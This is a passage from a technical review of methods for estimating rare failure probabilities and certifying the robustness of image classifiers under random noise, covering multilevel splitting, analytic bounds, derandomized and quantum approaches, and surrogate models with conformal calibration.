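5. If the level is 0, stop and report the running estimate.
6. Otherwise, pick N copies at random, with replacement, from those at or above the level.
7. Move each copy T times, refusing any move that takes its score below the level, and return to step 2.

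Webb and colleagues added step 4. If a network never fails, the scores keep rising without reaching 0, and the original algorithm would run forever. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would have been below P_min too.

The algorithm also adjusts the size of the proposed changes to keep each copy's acceptance rate near 23.4%, a standard target for random-walk moves. It halves the size when the rate is too low and raises it by 2% when the rate is too high. The copies that remain at the end all fail, so any estimate above 0 comes with counterexamples, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

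With N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, each round of moves takes 10 million forward passes. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes five rounds, or 50 million passes. Direct sampling needs 185 million passes for the same ideal accuracy, less than four times as many. At one in a billion, splitting needs 80 million passes and direct sampling needs about 120 billion.

### Tests against formal verification and direct sampling

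Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which had already shown that 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties can be violated and the other 328 cannot. They compared the method against direct sampling with 10 billion draws per property.

Both methods returned 0 for the 328 properties that cannot be violated. Direct sampling also returned 0 for eight of the 172 that can be, whereas splitting found a counterexample for every one. If 10 billion draws find no violation of a property, its failure probability is very probably below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Direct sampling took about 3 minutes per run, and splitting typically took about 3 seconds. That comparison is fair for the rarest failures but overstates splitting's advantage on common ones, for which direct sampling needs far fewer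 than 10 billion draws.

Where failures were common enough for direct sampling to be reliable, splitting agreed with it closely, and 30 repeated runs hardly differed. Using anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 copies made no visible difference. The survival share ρ mattered more. Values of 0.25 and 0.5 biased the estimates for the rarer events, especially with few moves per level, even though a larger ρ lowers the variance in theory. A larger ρ means more levels, so errors have more chances to accumulate. At ρ = 0.1, the estimates were almost the same with 100 moves as with 1,000.

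The image experiments needed more moves. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and added uniform noise to each pixel. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves for comparable results. Direct sampling with 5 billion draws took about 20 minutes per estimate, while splitting took a few minutes.

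The largest test used a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). Only 300 copies fitted in memory at once. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for 5 million direct draws, and the two methods agreed. But 5 million draws estimate p to within 10% only if p is at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. For rarer failures, the evidence that splitting is accurate is that its estimates stabilized as T grew.

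They also followed an MNIST network through training designed to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated p at noise sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using 50 test images and a P_min of e^(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The network was mostly robust at 0.1 from the start and improved at 0.2, but at 0.3 it became less robust after about 20 passes through the training data. The accompanying proof method could not have revealed this decline because it ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

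Webb and colleagues advise against using their measure when a real adversary chooses the inputs, because the nearest counterexample may lie in a region with probability below P_min, or even 0.

### Too few moves make a network look safer than it is

Whether splitting works depends on the number of moves T. If T is 0, the duplicates never change, so no copy ever scores higher than the best of the original N. Each of the first few levels still cuts the estimate to about a tenth of its previous value, and soon all N copies are duplicates of that best one. The next level is then their shared score, which every copy reaches, so step 3 multiplies the estimate by 1. Unless one of the original copies already failed, the estimate stays at roughly 1/N, and if P_min is well below that, the algorithm never stops. Splitting without moves therefore amounts to direct sampling with N draws.

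With a small positive T, the copies make slow progress because they stay close to their common parent, with scores just above the current level. The next level is then barely higher than the current one, so the algorithm needs more levels than it should, and each extra level lowers the estimate of p. Poor mixing therefore usually makes the estimate too small, which is dangerous in a safety test because the classifier looks more robust than it is.

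The tester can check for this by doubling T until the estimate stops rising. The estimate may still settle at the wrong value if the copies all sit on one side of a region that the moves cannot cross.

### Replacing one copy at a time

Guyader and colleagues take the opposite approach to discarding 90% of the copies at once. Their last-particle algorithm removes only the copy with the lowest score, makes that score the new level, and replaces the copy with a duplicate of one of the others, moved T times without falling below the level. It repeats this until even the lowest score has passed 0. Each step removes one copy in N, so if the algorithm takes M steps, the estimate is

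p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^M.

The statistical behaviour of this estimate can be described exactly. Let Λ be minus the logarithm of the probability that a fresh noisy copy scores above the current level. Λ rises from 0 to −ln p as the level rises to 0. If the score has a continuous distribution, the value of Λ at the score of a random copy follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the network. The smallest of N such values is exponential with mean 1/N. Because the exponential distribution has no memory, the remaining copies' values, measured from the new level, again follow the exponential distribution with mean 1 after the replacement. Each step therefore increases Λ by an independent amount with mean 1/N.

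The number of steps M needed to cover the distance −ln p therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. From this it follows that p̂ is unbiased and has a relative variance of

p^(−1/N) − 1, or about −ln(p)/N.

For p equal to one in a million and N = 1,000, the squared relative error is 0.0139, so the relative error is about 12%. The algorithm takes about 13,800 steps, and with 50 moves per step it needs about 690,000 forward passes. Direct sampling needs 72 million for the same accuracy. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities with the same N and T.

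| Failure probability p | Steps | Relative error | Passes for splitting | Passes for direct sampling, same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 8.3% | 345,000 | 144,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13,800 | 11.8% | 690,000 | 72 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20,700 | 14.5% | 1.04 million | 48 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 27,600 | 16.7% | 1.38 million | 36 trillion |

With 50 moves per step, splitting is more efficient than direct sampling when the failure probability p is below about 3 in 10,000. With 1,000 moves per step, p must be below about 7 in a million, so direct sampling is the better choice for many ordinary images.

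Guyader and colleagues also give a confidence interval. The logarithm of p̂ is approximately normal, which makes the interval lopsided around p̂. At 95% confidence it runs approximately from

p̂ · exp(−2√(−ln(p̂)/N)) to p̂ · exp(+2√(−ln(p̂)/N)).

If p̂ is one in a million and N is 1,000, the interval goes from 0.79 to 1.27 in a million.

Guyader and colleagues tried the algorithm on a copy-protection problem, estimating the chance that a DVD player mistakes an unmarked film for a watermarked one. This probability has an exact formula for the detector they chose, and they set the threshold to make it 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The data had 20 dimensions, and the algorithm made 20 moves per step. Over 100 runs, the scatter of the estimates matched the theory, even with as few as 10 copies. With 5,000 copies, the relative error is about 7% after some 2.4 million evaluations of the detector. Direct sampling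 would need 4.5 trillion for the same error. They call this problem extremely regular and expect others to behave less well.

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased however many copies each step replaces. They also proved that, for a large number of copies, replacing one per step gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation. By their formula, a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶ takes about 20,500 draws, counting each replacement as one draw, compared with 32,400 for the six-level scheme with independent draws.

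The main practical drawback is that the steps must run one after another, while graphics processors are fast only when they handle many inputs at once. *Moving Particles* (2014) partly solves this by running the algorithm K times independently, with N copies in each run, and adding up the steps. The estimated failure probability is then 1 − 1/(KN) raised to the total number of steps. A sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so ten machines with 100 copies each are as accurate as one machine with 1,000, and each takes only a tenth of the steps. But each run has fewer copies to duplicate, so it relies more on the moves to keep them different.

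### Testing against a limit instead of estimating p

A manufacturer may only need to know whether p is below some critical value p_c. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the last-particle algorithm into a test of this question. The test runs for at most m steps, a limit fixed in advance. If every score is above 0 at some step, the test stops and rejects the network. Otherwise, it certifies after m steps that p is below p_c.

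By the Poisson argument, Λ after m steps is the sum of m independent exponential amounts with mean 1/N, so it follows a gamma distribution. Tit and colleagues choose m so that Λ is less than −ln p_c with probability only α. If p is at least p_c, the test then certifies the network with probability at most α, for any number of copies. With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, m is 167.

The number of steps grows only as ln(1/p_c), and each step takes t forward passes. Tit and colleagues report that their last-particle test needs four orders of magnitude fewer forward passes than Webb and colleagues' method, because it typically uses 2 copies and 50 moves instead of about 1,000 of each. That figure is per iteration. At p_c = 10⁻³⁰, the last-particle test needs up to 167 iterations and the other method about 30, so the reduction in total passes is closer to a factor of 3,600.

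Two copies (N = 2) are enough for a test but not for an estimate. At p = 10⁻⁶, they give p̂ a relative error of more than 3,000%. The test also rarely passes networks whose p is just below the limit p_c. For p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and N = 2, a network needs a p about 1.6 million times smaller than p_c to have an even chance of passing. With N = 20, the factor falls to about 80, but m rises to 1,470.

Tit and colleagues compared their test with ERAN, a set of formal verification tools, on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, using N = 2, p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰ and 40 moves per step. A network that never fails always passes, so the test certified all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe. It rejected 103 of the 112 that ERAN found unsafe and wrongly certified the other 9. It also gave an answer in the 6 cases where ERAN gave none, and it was faster on four of the five properties.

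On MNIST, with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, the test certified 85% of the images in about 1 second each, while an incomplete but rigorous verifier proved 22% in about 9 seconds. The verifier shows that no failing input exists, whereas the test indicates only that p is below 10⁻³⁵. The share of images with no failing input lies between 22% and 85%.

The largest test covered 100 ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly. At a noise size of 0.02, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵, the method certified 81% of the images for a ResNet-50 and took 1,537 passes per image on average. At 0.06 it certified 59%.

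### Moves that follow the gradient

All of these methods propose changes at random and use the network only to accept or reject them. In 2023, Tit and colleagues used the network's gradient to favor changes that raise the score. This method needs a distribution that varies smoothly, but a level cuts the distribution off abruptly, so Tit and colleagues replaced the levels with weights. A copy that fails has weight 1, and any other copy has weight e^(βs), where β starts at 0 and rises in stages. At β = 1, a copy with s = −2.8 has weight 0.06 and one with s = −0.1 has weight 0.90. When β is 0, every copy has weight 1. As β grows without limit, the weight of every copy that doesn't fail tends to 0, so the average weight under the original noise tends to p. The algorithm estimates this average as a product of ratios, one for each increase in β, just as splitting multiplies conditional probabilities.

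They tried two kinds of moves. Langevin moves take a small step along the gradient and add random noise. Hamiltonian moves treat the copy like a ball that gets a random push and then rolls for several steps across the landscape that the weights define. Both end with an accept-or-reject rule that keeps the distribution correct. Since a gradient takes extra computation, each one counts as two forward passes in the comparison.

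On a linear toy problem at p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods were more accurate for the same number of passes, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods had many passes. At p = 10⁻¹², the gradient methods remained more accurate even with many passes.

The difference was larger on an MNIST network with a reference p of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Webb and colleagues' method gave far too low a probability with few moves and reached the reference only with at least 500 moves per level. With Hamiltonian moves, 10 were enough, and the results scattered much less. The number of passes falls by less than a factor of fifty, because each Hamiltonian move takes several gradients and the two methods use different numbers of stages. The black-box runs with 200 moves or more also used only 8 or 16 copies, which explains some of their scatter. At a larger noise size, where p was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, using the gradient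 still reduced the scatter, but the bias of the random-walk methods was less obvious.

Two tests used ImageNet photographs. On MobileNetV2, a compact network with 3.4 million parameters, both random-walk methods underestimated the reference failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹. On a ResNet-18 with a reference probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, Webb and colleagues' method returned 0 even with many copies and moves.

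The MNIST reference values in these comparisons come from long runs of the Hamiltonian method itself, so a systematic error shared by the short and long runs would not show up. For the easier MNIST problem, about 590 million direct draws would have given an independent reference to within 10%, fewer than the 5 billion that Webb and colleagues used on a similar network. The plots also average the logarithms of the estimates, which gives a lower value than the logarithm of their average whenever the estimates vary. Tit and colleagues attribute part of the apparent underestimation to skewed estimates, many of them too low and a few far too high.

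### Can splitting certify a network?

Cohen and colleagues chose direct sampling for randomized smoothing because Webb and colleagues' method appeared to have no formal high-probability guarantee. Webb and colleagues report that their estimates vary little and agree closely with direct sampling, but they indeed give no bound on the probability that an estimate is too low by a given amount.

The 2021 test addresses part of this problem, because its error level α holds for any number of copies, even two, without a normal approximation. If it were fully valid, it would make large radii much easier to certify. Certifying a radius of 4σ at α = 0.001 requires showing that p is below 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With N = 2, the test does this in 37 steps, or 1,850 passes at 50 moves per step, compared with 218,000 passes for direct sampling.

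However, the calculation assumes that every replacement copy is an independent draw from exactly the right distribution, which is the noise distribution restricted to scores above the current level. Guyader and colleagues call this the idealized algorithm and say it is impossible to run in general. Bréhier and colleagues describe the assumption as a severe limitation, although they expect the conclusions to remain qualitatively right for the algorithm used in practice. Exact draws are possible in a few simple cases, such as a linear score under Gaussian noise. For a real network, each replacement is a duplicate that has been moved a finite number of times, so it is not exactly independent and, in general, does not follow exactly the right distribution.

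To address the gap, Tit and colleagues prove that the distribution of the level after m steps approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves t grows, if the random proposal has a density with a positive lower bound. The theorem doesn't give the number of moves needed for a particular network, and the lower bound can be extremely small for an image with 3,072 numbers. The guarantee is therefore exact in the number of copies but only asymptotic in the number of moves.

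Tit and colleagues attribute the nine false certificates on ACAS Xu to a p_c that was not low enough. If so, the failing regions hold less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the noise probability. These networks have only five inputs, so a cube holding that share would span a ten-billionth of each input's range. A very thin sliver could also have that volume, but it seems more likely that in some of the nine cases the moves never reached the failures. Tit and colleagues note that ten repetitions gave the same decisions, but this does not distinguish the two explanations, because chains that cannot reach a region miss it every time.

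No choice of t can close the gap for every network, for the same reason that no proposal could in importance sampling. A network may fail only in tiny, randomly scattered pockets that together hold one millionth of the probability, and the scores around them may not indicate where they are. A splitting run of 690,000 passes would miss every pocket about half of the time, and would then behave exactly as it does on a network that never fails. The idealized algorithm would find the pockets, because at a high enough level nearly all of its samples would come from them.

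Such a network is contrived, and in a real network the score usually rises gradually on the way to a failure, which is why splitting works as well as it does. But a claim that p is below 10⁻¹⁵ after fewer than 2,000 passes, as in the ImageNet test, depends almost entirely on the assumption that the moves can reach the failures, wherever they are, by following the score. Smoothing certificates are valued because they hold for any base classifier, whereas a radius obtained by splitting would hold only for classifiers on which the moves mix well.

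Other proofs about splitting avoid the idealized assumption but don't supply a certificate either. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that the estimate is unbiased without perfect sampling, whatever the score and the number of copies. Their result covers random paths of a system that changes over time, such as a molecule moving from one stable shape to another. The algorithm can copy such a path up to the moment it reaches a level and simulate the rest again, which gives a correct new path. This doesn't work for a noisy photograph, which has no earlier states to restart from. Their experiments also show that, with too few runs, two different scores can give confidence intervals that don't overlap, even though both estimates are unbiased.

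Tit and colleagues prove that the estimate from their 2023 gradient version is unbiased and converges to p as the number of copies grows. They acknowledge that this guarantee is only asymptotic. Their proof treats the values of β as fixed, but the algorithm chooses them from the current copies, which may introduce a small bias.

Even an exactly unbiased estimate of the failure probability p would guarantee only a lower bound on p, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds p/α with probability at most α, so α times the estimate is a lower bound on p with confidence at least 1 − α. An estimator that returned 1 in one run out of a million and 0 in all the others would be unbiased for p = 10⁻⁶, yet nearly every run would give an estimate of 0.

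## Replacing fresh sampling with exact, transferred or learned estimates

Splitting still runs the network thousands of times for each photograph. Other methods avoid most or all of these runs by calculating the failure probability from the network's weights, reusing samples from an earlier version of the network, or training a second network to predict the result of sampling. Depending on the method, the result may be guaranteed with complete certainty, with less than complete certainty, or not at all.

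### Noise with only a few possible values

CERTIFY has to sample because Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values. If the noise had only a few hundred possible values, the tester could run the network once for each and calculate p_A exactly, with no need for an error level α.

Enumerating every noisy input is infeasible when noise acts independently on every pixel, even if each pixel has only two values. Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, consider inputs of n bits, each of which the noise may flip. An exact answer requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ versions of the input, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40.

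Derandomized smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, avoids this explosion by letting a single random number determine the noise on every pixel. For example, it can turn each pixel of a photograph black or white depending on whether the pixel's value exceeds a threshold. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, there are 255 useful thresholds, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 254.5. Each pixel uses its own fixed shift of one shared random threshold, so there are only 255 black-and-white versions of the photograph, and the network can classify them all.

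Raising or lowering one pixel by one level changes exactly one of the 255 versions. If the network labels 230 versions "cat" and 25 "dog", "cat" leads by 205 votes. An attacker who makes 102 one-level changes, spread over the pixels in any way, can alter at most 102 versions and reduce the lead by at most 204, so the majority vote over all the versions is still "cat". The proof adds up the effects of the individual changes, so the pixels do not need independent noise.

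The same counting works against an attacker who repaints a small patch. The network classifies a 32-pixel-wide image 32 times, each time seeing only a different vertical strip 4 pixels wide. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips, and each changed vote reduces the lead by at most 2, so the patch cannot change a prediction of "cat" that leads by more than 16 votes.

These certificates take 255 and 32 forward passes and are never wrong, but they cover only particular kinds of attack. The first covers attacks whose pixel changes add up to at most 102 levels, or 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers, that guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.40/√3072, about 0.007. The base classifier must also work on black-and-white images or narrow strips, so it usually needs training on them.

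### Bounding the failure probability analytically

A second exact approach keeps Gaussian noise and analyses the network instead. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, describe PROVEN, a 2019 method by Weng and colleagues, as the most scalable of the earlier analytic methods. It starts from linear bound propagation, a standard technique in formal verification, which finds two linear functions that enclose the network's output over a region of inputs. Let the output be the margin of "cat" over "dog", so that the label changes when it reaches zero, and let a·x + b be the lower linear function. Under Gaussian noise a linear function is a normal variable, so the margin stays positive with probability at least

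Φ((a·x₀ + b)/(σ‖a‖)).

Unlike direct sampling, this takes the same single calculation whether failures have a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

Real networks bend, and then the two linear functions may lie far apart. Consider a margin that depends on one standard normal variable t,

3 − t − max(0, t − 1),

where the last term is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of such networks. The margin reaches zero at t = 2, so the true failure probability is 0.0228. The verifier first restricts t to a range such as −4 to 4, which leaves out a probability of 0.00006. Within that range the unit lies between 0 and the line 0.375(t + 4), so the margin lies between 1.5 − 1.375t and 3 − t. These reach zero at t = 1.09 and t = 3, and the verifier can conclude only that p is between 0.0013 and 0.138.

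BaB-prob tightens such bounds by branch and bound. It splits the problem by whether the input to a unit is negative, because the unit is exactly linear on each side. In the example, the margin is 4 − 2t where t is at least 1 and 3 − t elsewhere. All the failures lie in the first part, and both bounds equal 0.0228. In a larger network, the method repeatedly takes the part with the widest gap between its bounds, splits it at another unit, and adds up the bounds over all parts. It gives priority to units whose input sign the linear bounds already determine for nearly all of the noise, because splitting at such a unit gives tighter probability bounds.

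Wang and Tsiotras prove that the bounds are always valid and that, for ReLU networks, enough splitting will determine whether p is below the required limit. But the number of parts can double with every unit, so on a large network time may run out first, leaving a valid but wide interval. Replacing the unbounded noise with a bounded region also widens the interval, so showing that p is below one in a million requires a region that leaves out less than one millionth of the probability. A part with many conditions requires the probability that many correlated normal variables are all negative, which has no simple formula. For non-Gaussian noise, Wang and Tsiotras suggest numerical integration or Monte Carlo sampling. This sampling needs no forward passes, but it makes the bound statistical again.

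The tests of BaB-prob covered untrained networks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and benchmarks from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools. It outperformed earlier methods on problems with medium- to high-dimensional inputs, where earlier branch-and-bound methods for probabilities become impractical because they split the input space. Such a verifier could also certify a smoothed classifier. For ten classes, the tester would compute an upper bound on the probability that each of the nine rivals beats "cat" and add the bounds. A total below 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ certifies a radius of 4σ. However, Cohen and colleagues' theorem was attractive because it worked for networks far too large to verify, and using an analytic bound on p_A gives up that advantage.

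### Quantum amplitude estimation

Wollschläger and colleagues propose using a quantum computer to handle the 2ⁿ versions of an n-bit input. A circuit prepares a superposition, a single quantum state that contains every version, weighted to match the noise probabilities. This state has one part that the classifier assigns to class 1 and one that it does not, and the angle between the state and these parts depends on the probability to be estimated. Repeatedly applying a circuit that contains the classifier rotates the state by a multiple of this angle, which makes the angle easier to measure. The error therefore falls as one over the number of applications, compared with one over the square root of the number of draws for direct sampling.

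By the standard error bound for amplitude estimation, one run needs 65,536 applications to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%, and it succeeds about 81% of the time. Wollschläger and colleagues' algorithm repeats the run 17 ln(1/α) times, or 118 times at α = 0.001, for a total of about 7.7 million applications. Direct sampling needs about 1.1 billion draws for the same accuracy and confidence.

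The classifier must run as a quantum circuit, so the saving does not carry over to a network on a graphics processor. Continuous noise is also a problem. According to Wollschläger and colleagues, an earlier proposal for Gaussian smoothing had to replace the noise with a discrete grid, and its lower bound held only for the grid version, not for the true probability. They avoid this by starting from discrete data.

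### Reusing samples from an earlier network

Developers often change a network slightly after certifying it, for example by rounding its weights to make it run faster. Certifying the new network from scratch discards the information from the old samples. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, a 2024 paper by Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, addresses this case.

The bound follows from one inequality. Let f be the old network, f′ the new one, and d the probability that they return different classes on the same noisy copy. Whenever f returns "cat" and the two agree, f′ returns "cat" as well. The new network's top-class probability is therefore at least p_A − d, and its certified radius is at least

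σΦ⁻¹(p_A − d).

The tester already has a lower bound on p_A from the old certificate and needs only an upper bound on d. If each bound has error level α/2, the result is as valid as an ordinary certificate at level α. Both bounds can use the same noisy copies, because adding error levels does not require independence. If the tester has stored the random seeds and the old network's outputs, only the new network has to run.

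Comparing the old and new networks needs fewer samples than a fresh vote because each comparison has a lower variance. If the networks disagree on 0.1% of copies, the variance of a single comparison is 0.001, while that of a single vote with p_A = 0.7 is 0.21. If the old certificate used 100,000 copies of such an image, comparing the networks on 10,000 copies gives a lower bound of 0.693 on the new top-class probability and a radius of 0.50σ. Ten thousand fresh votes would give a radius of 0.48σ, and matching the transferred bound would take about 38,000.

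With a disagreement of 0.5%, the transferred bound is hardly better than 10,000 fresh votes, because the inequality counts every disagreement as a lost vote for "cat". Transferring the bound does not help with large radii either, because showing that two networks almost never disagree is itself a rare-event problem. Even if all 100,000 old copies agreed and the new network matches the old one on all 10,000 compared copies, the transferred bound on p_A is 0.99916, compared with 0.99931 from 10,000 unanimous fresh votes. The method also needs an old certificate for the same photograph, so it speeds up repeated evaluation on a fixed test set but not certification of new inputs.

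### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy forward passes with a formula. The method has four steps.

1. Run the network once on the clean photograph, and use its gradients to approximate the last hidden layer by a linear function of the noise.
2. Treat the logits as jointly normal, with a mean and covariance calculated from this linear function and from an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
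3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of numbers that add up to 1. A formula called the Laplace bridge gives its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often "cat" has the largest probability, and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from the count.

The draws in the last step take almost no time because they don't run a network. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and an ImageNet image 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

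The confidence bound covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. If the Dirichlet distribution is wrong, more draws give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Lin and colleagues prove that this distribution is close to the normal model of the logits when the covariance is small, but their bound contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the error of the linear approximation in the first step. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 28 away from the original, so the gradient at the clean image may poorly predict how the network behaves there.

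The paper's own comparison suggests that this error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, direct sampling found 8.4% of the test images correct and certified at radius 0, while the Laplace-bridged method reported 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. With 100,000 copies, direct sampling certifies radius 0 whenever the correct class has a probability above about 0.505, so its figure is close to the truth. The new method therefore appears to have certified at least three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 images without justification. The more plausible explanation is that the formula describes the network well near the clean photograph but not under the noise on which the smoothing theorem depends. Lin and colleagues instead present the difference as greater robustness and as freedom from training with noise.

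### Training a network to predict the class counts

Bhardwaj and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, on the results of direct sampling. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image in the dataset and recorded the share of copies assigned to each class. The surrogate learns to predict these shares from the clean image. Both networks belong to the same family of residual networks. Training minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the predicted and recorded distributions differ.

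To certify a new image, the tester first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to find the top class, as CERTIFY does. If the surrogate predicts the same class, the tester multiplies the surrogate's predicted share by 100,000 and uses the result in the Clopper-Pearson formula as if it were a real count. Otherwise, the tester abstains.

The average certified radius fell by 5% to 10%, whereas sampling only 100 copies reduced it by more than half. The abstract gives a speed-up of nearly 600 times, but the timing section gives a reduction of "approximately 600%". In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the method took 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and direct sampling took 9.8 seconds, about 25 times as long.

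None of this yields a certificate, because the confidence formula assumes that 100,000 samples were drawn. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.99 for an image whose true p_A is 0.95. The formula returns a lower bound of 0.989 and a radius of 2.29σ, although the true radius is 1.64σ. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the radius.

### Calibrating the surrogate

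In RRISE, Park and colleagues add the missing step. Their surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its final part, using targets computed from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. They minimize cross-entropy instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so random errors in the sampled targets average out in its gradient.

They then measure how much the surrogate overestimates p_A on images not used to train it. With 1,000 such images and a total error level of 0.05, the procedure is as follows.

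1. For each calibration image, record the surrogate's top class and its predicted probability q.
2. Run the base classifier on noisy copies of the image, and compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class, at error level 0.001.
3. Subtract this bound from q. The difference is large where the surrogate is too optimistic.
4. Sort the 1,000 differences and take the 952nd smallest as the offset δ.
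5. For each new image, use q − δ as the lower bound on p_A, and convert it into a radius.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,001. It exceeds δ with probability at most 0.049, and adding 0.001 for the Clopper-Pearson bounds brings the total to 0.05. This method of ranking held-out errors is called conformal calibration. When q − δ exceeds 1/2, the surrogate's class is also the smoothed classifier's class, as in CERTIFY. RRISE therefore doesn't need the 100 noisy copies that Bhardwaj and colleagues use.

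The table gives the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified at radius 0. It compares RRISE with direct sampling on 10,000 copies, and with a surrogate trained by Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, to which Park and colleagues added the same calibration.

| Dataset | Direct sampling | RRISE | Jensen-Shannon surrogate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 87.50% |
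| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 72.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 17.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 22.37% |

RRISE loses at most 0.84 percentage points, but all of these results use an error level of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. Certification at radius 0 is also the easiest test, because it requires only that the bound exceed 1/2. The calibration images made up a tenth of the test set and are included in the reported averages, which may slightly inflate the results.

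A stricter error level makes the offset δ larger. The same offset applies to every image, so no certified radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 2.05σ for an offset of 0.02. The tester needs at least 1,999 calibration images to reach a total error level of 0.001, split equally between the two sources of error. With exactly that number, δ is the largest difference among them, so if the surrogate is too high by 0.3 on even one image, no certified radius can exceed 0.52σ.

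### How a marginal guarantee can fail for one image

CERTIFY gives a per-input guarantee, meaning that for any photograph, at most a fraction α of runs return a false bound. Conformal calibration gives a marginal guarantee, which limits the share of false bounds across a population of photographs, but the bounds for some photographs may be false on every run.

Suppose 1% of the photographs in a population were taken at night. For daytime photographs, the surrogate overestimates p_A by at most 0.01. For a typical night photograph, it predicts 0.95 for "cat", but the true p_A is 0.55. The tester calibrates on 1,000 photographs at level 0.02, which ignores roughly the 20 largest differences, including about 10 from night photographs. The offset is therefore about 0.01.

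A new night photograph gets a lower bound of 0.94 and a radius of 1.55σ, while its true radius is 0.13σ. The marginal guarantee holds, because only 1% of all certificates are false. But every night photograph gets a false certificate, and rerunning the surrogate does not change it. With CERTIFY at α = 0.02, the same photograph would get a false bound in at most one run out of 50. If the system moved to a camera used only at night, all of its certificates would be false. The guarantee would no longer apply, because the new images would not come from the calibrated population.

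Park and colleagues mention such shifts as a limitation and suggest monitoring or recalibration. An attacker can also cause a shift deliberately, because the surrogate is an ordinary network that sees the image without noise, and the attacker can search for a small perturbation that makes it overconfident. The calibration covers only unaltered photographs from the population. Evaluations that calculate radii from unaltered test images avoid this problem.

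### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents a marginal guarantee that accounts for an attacker. The tester fixes a radius r and uses a proxy, a quick rule that approves or rejects each incoming image, for example by approving it if the classifier's highest class score exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an image whose prediction an attacker has already changed. Under the guarantee, false approvals make up at most a fraction α, averaged over future photographs, whichever perturbation of length up to r the attacker chooses for each.

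This works for two reasons. First, if a full certificate approves the clean photograph, no perturbation within r can change the prediction, so false approvals can come only from photographs that the full certificate rejects. The tester can count how often the proxy approves such photographs in the calibration set, without labels. Second, the proxy takes a noisy copy of the photograph as input, so by the smoothing theorem a perturbation of length r can raise its average approval rate under noise from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

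For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, at most Φ(−1.645 − 0.28), or 2.7%, of clean photographs may pass the proxy but fail the full certificate. With 1,000 calibration photographs, the tester raises λ until at most 26 do so. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as photographs, so a single calibration set can give a rate above α. Zargarbashi and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not hold separately for each class or subpopulation. It allows the attacker to know the network completely but not the noise, which the tester draws afresh for every image.

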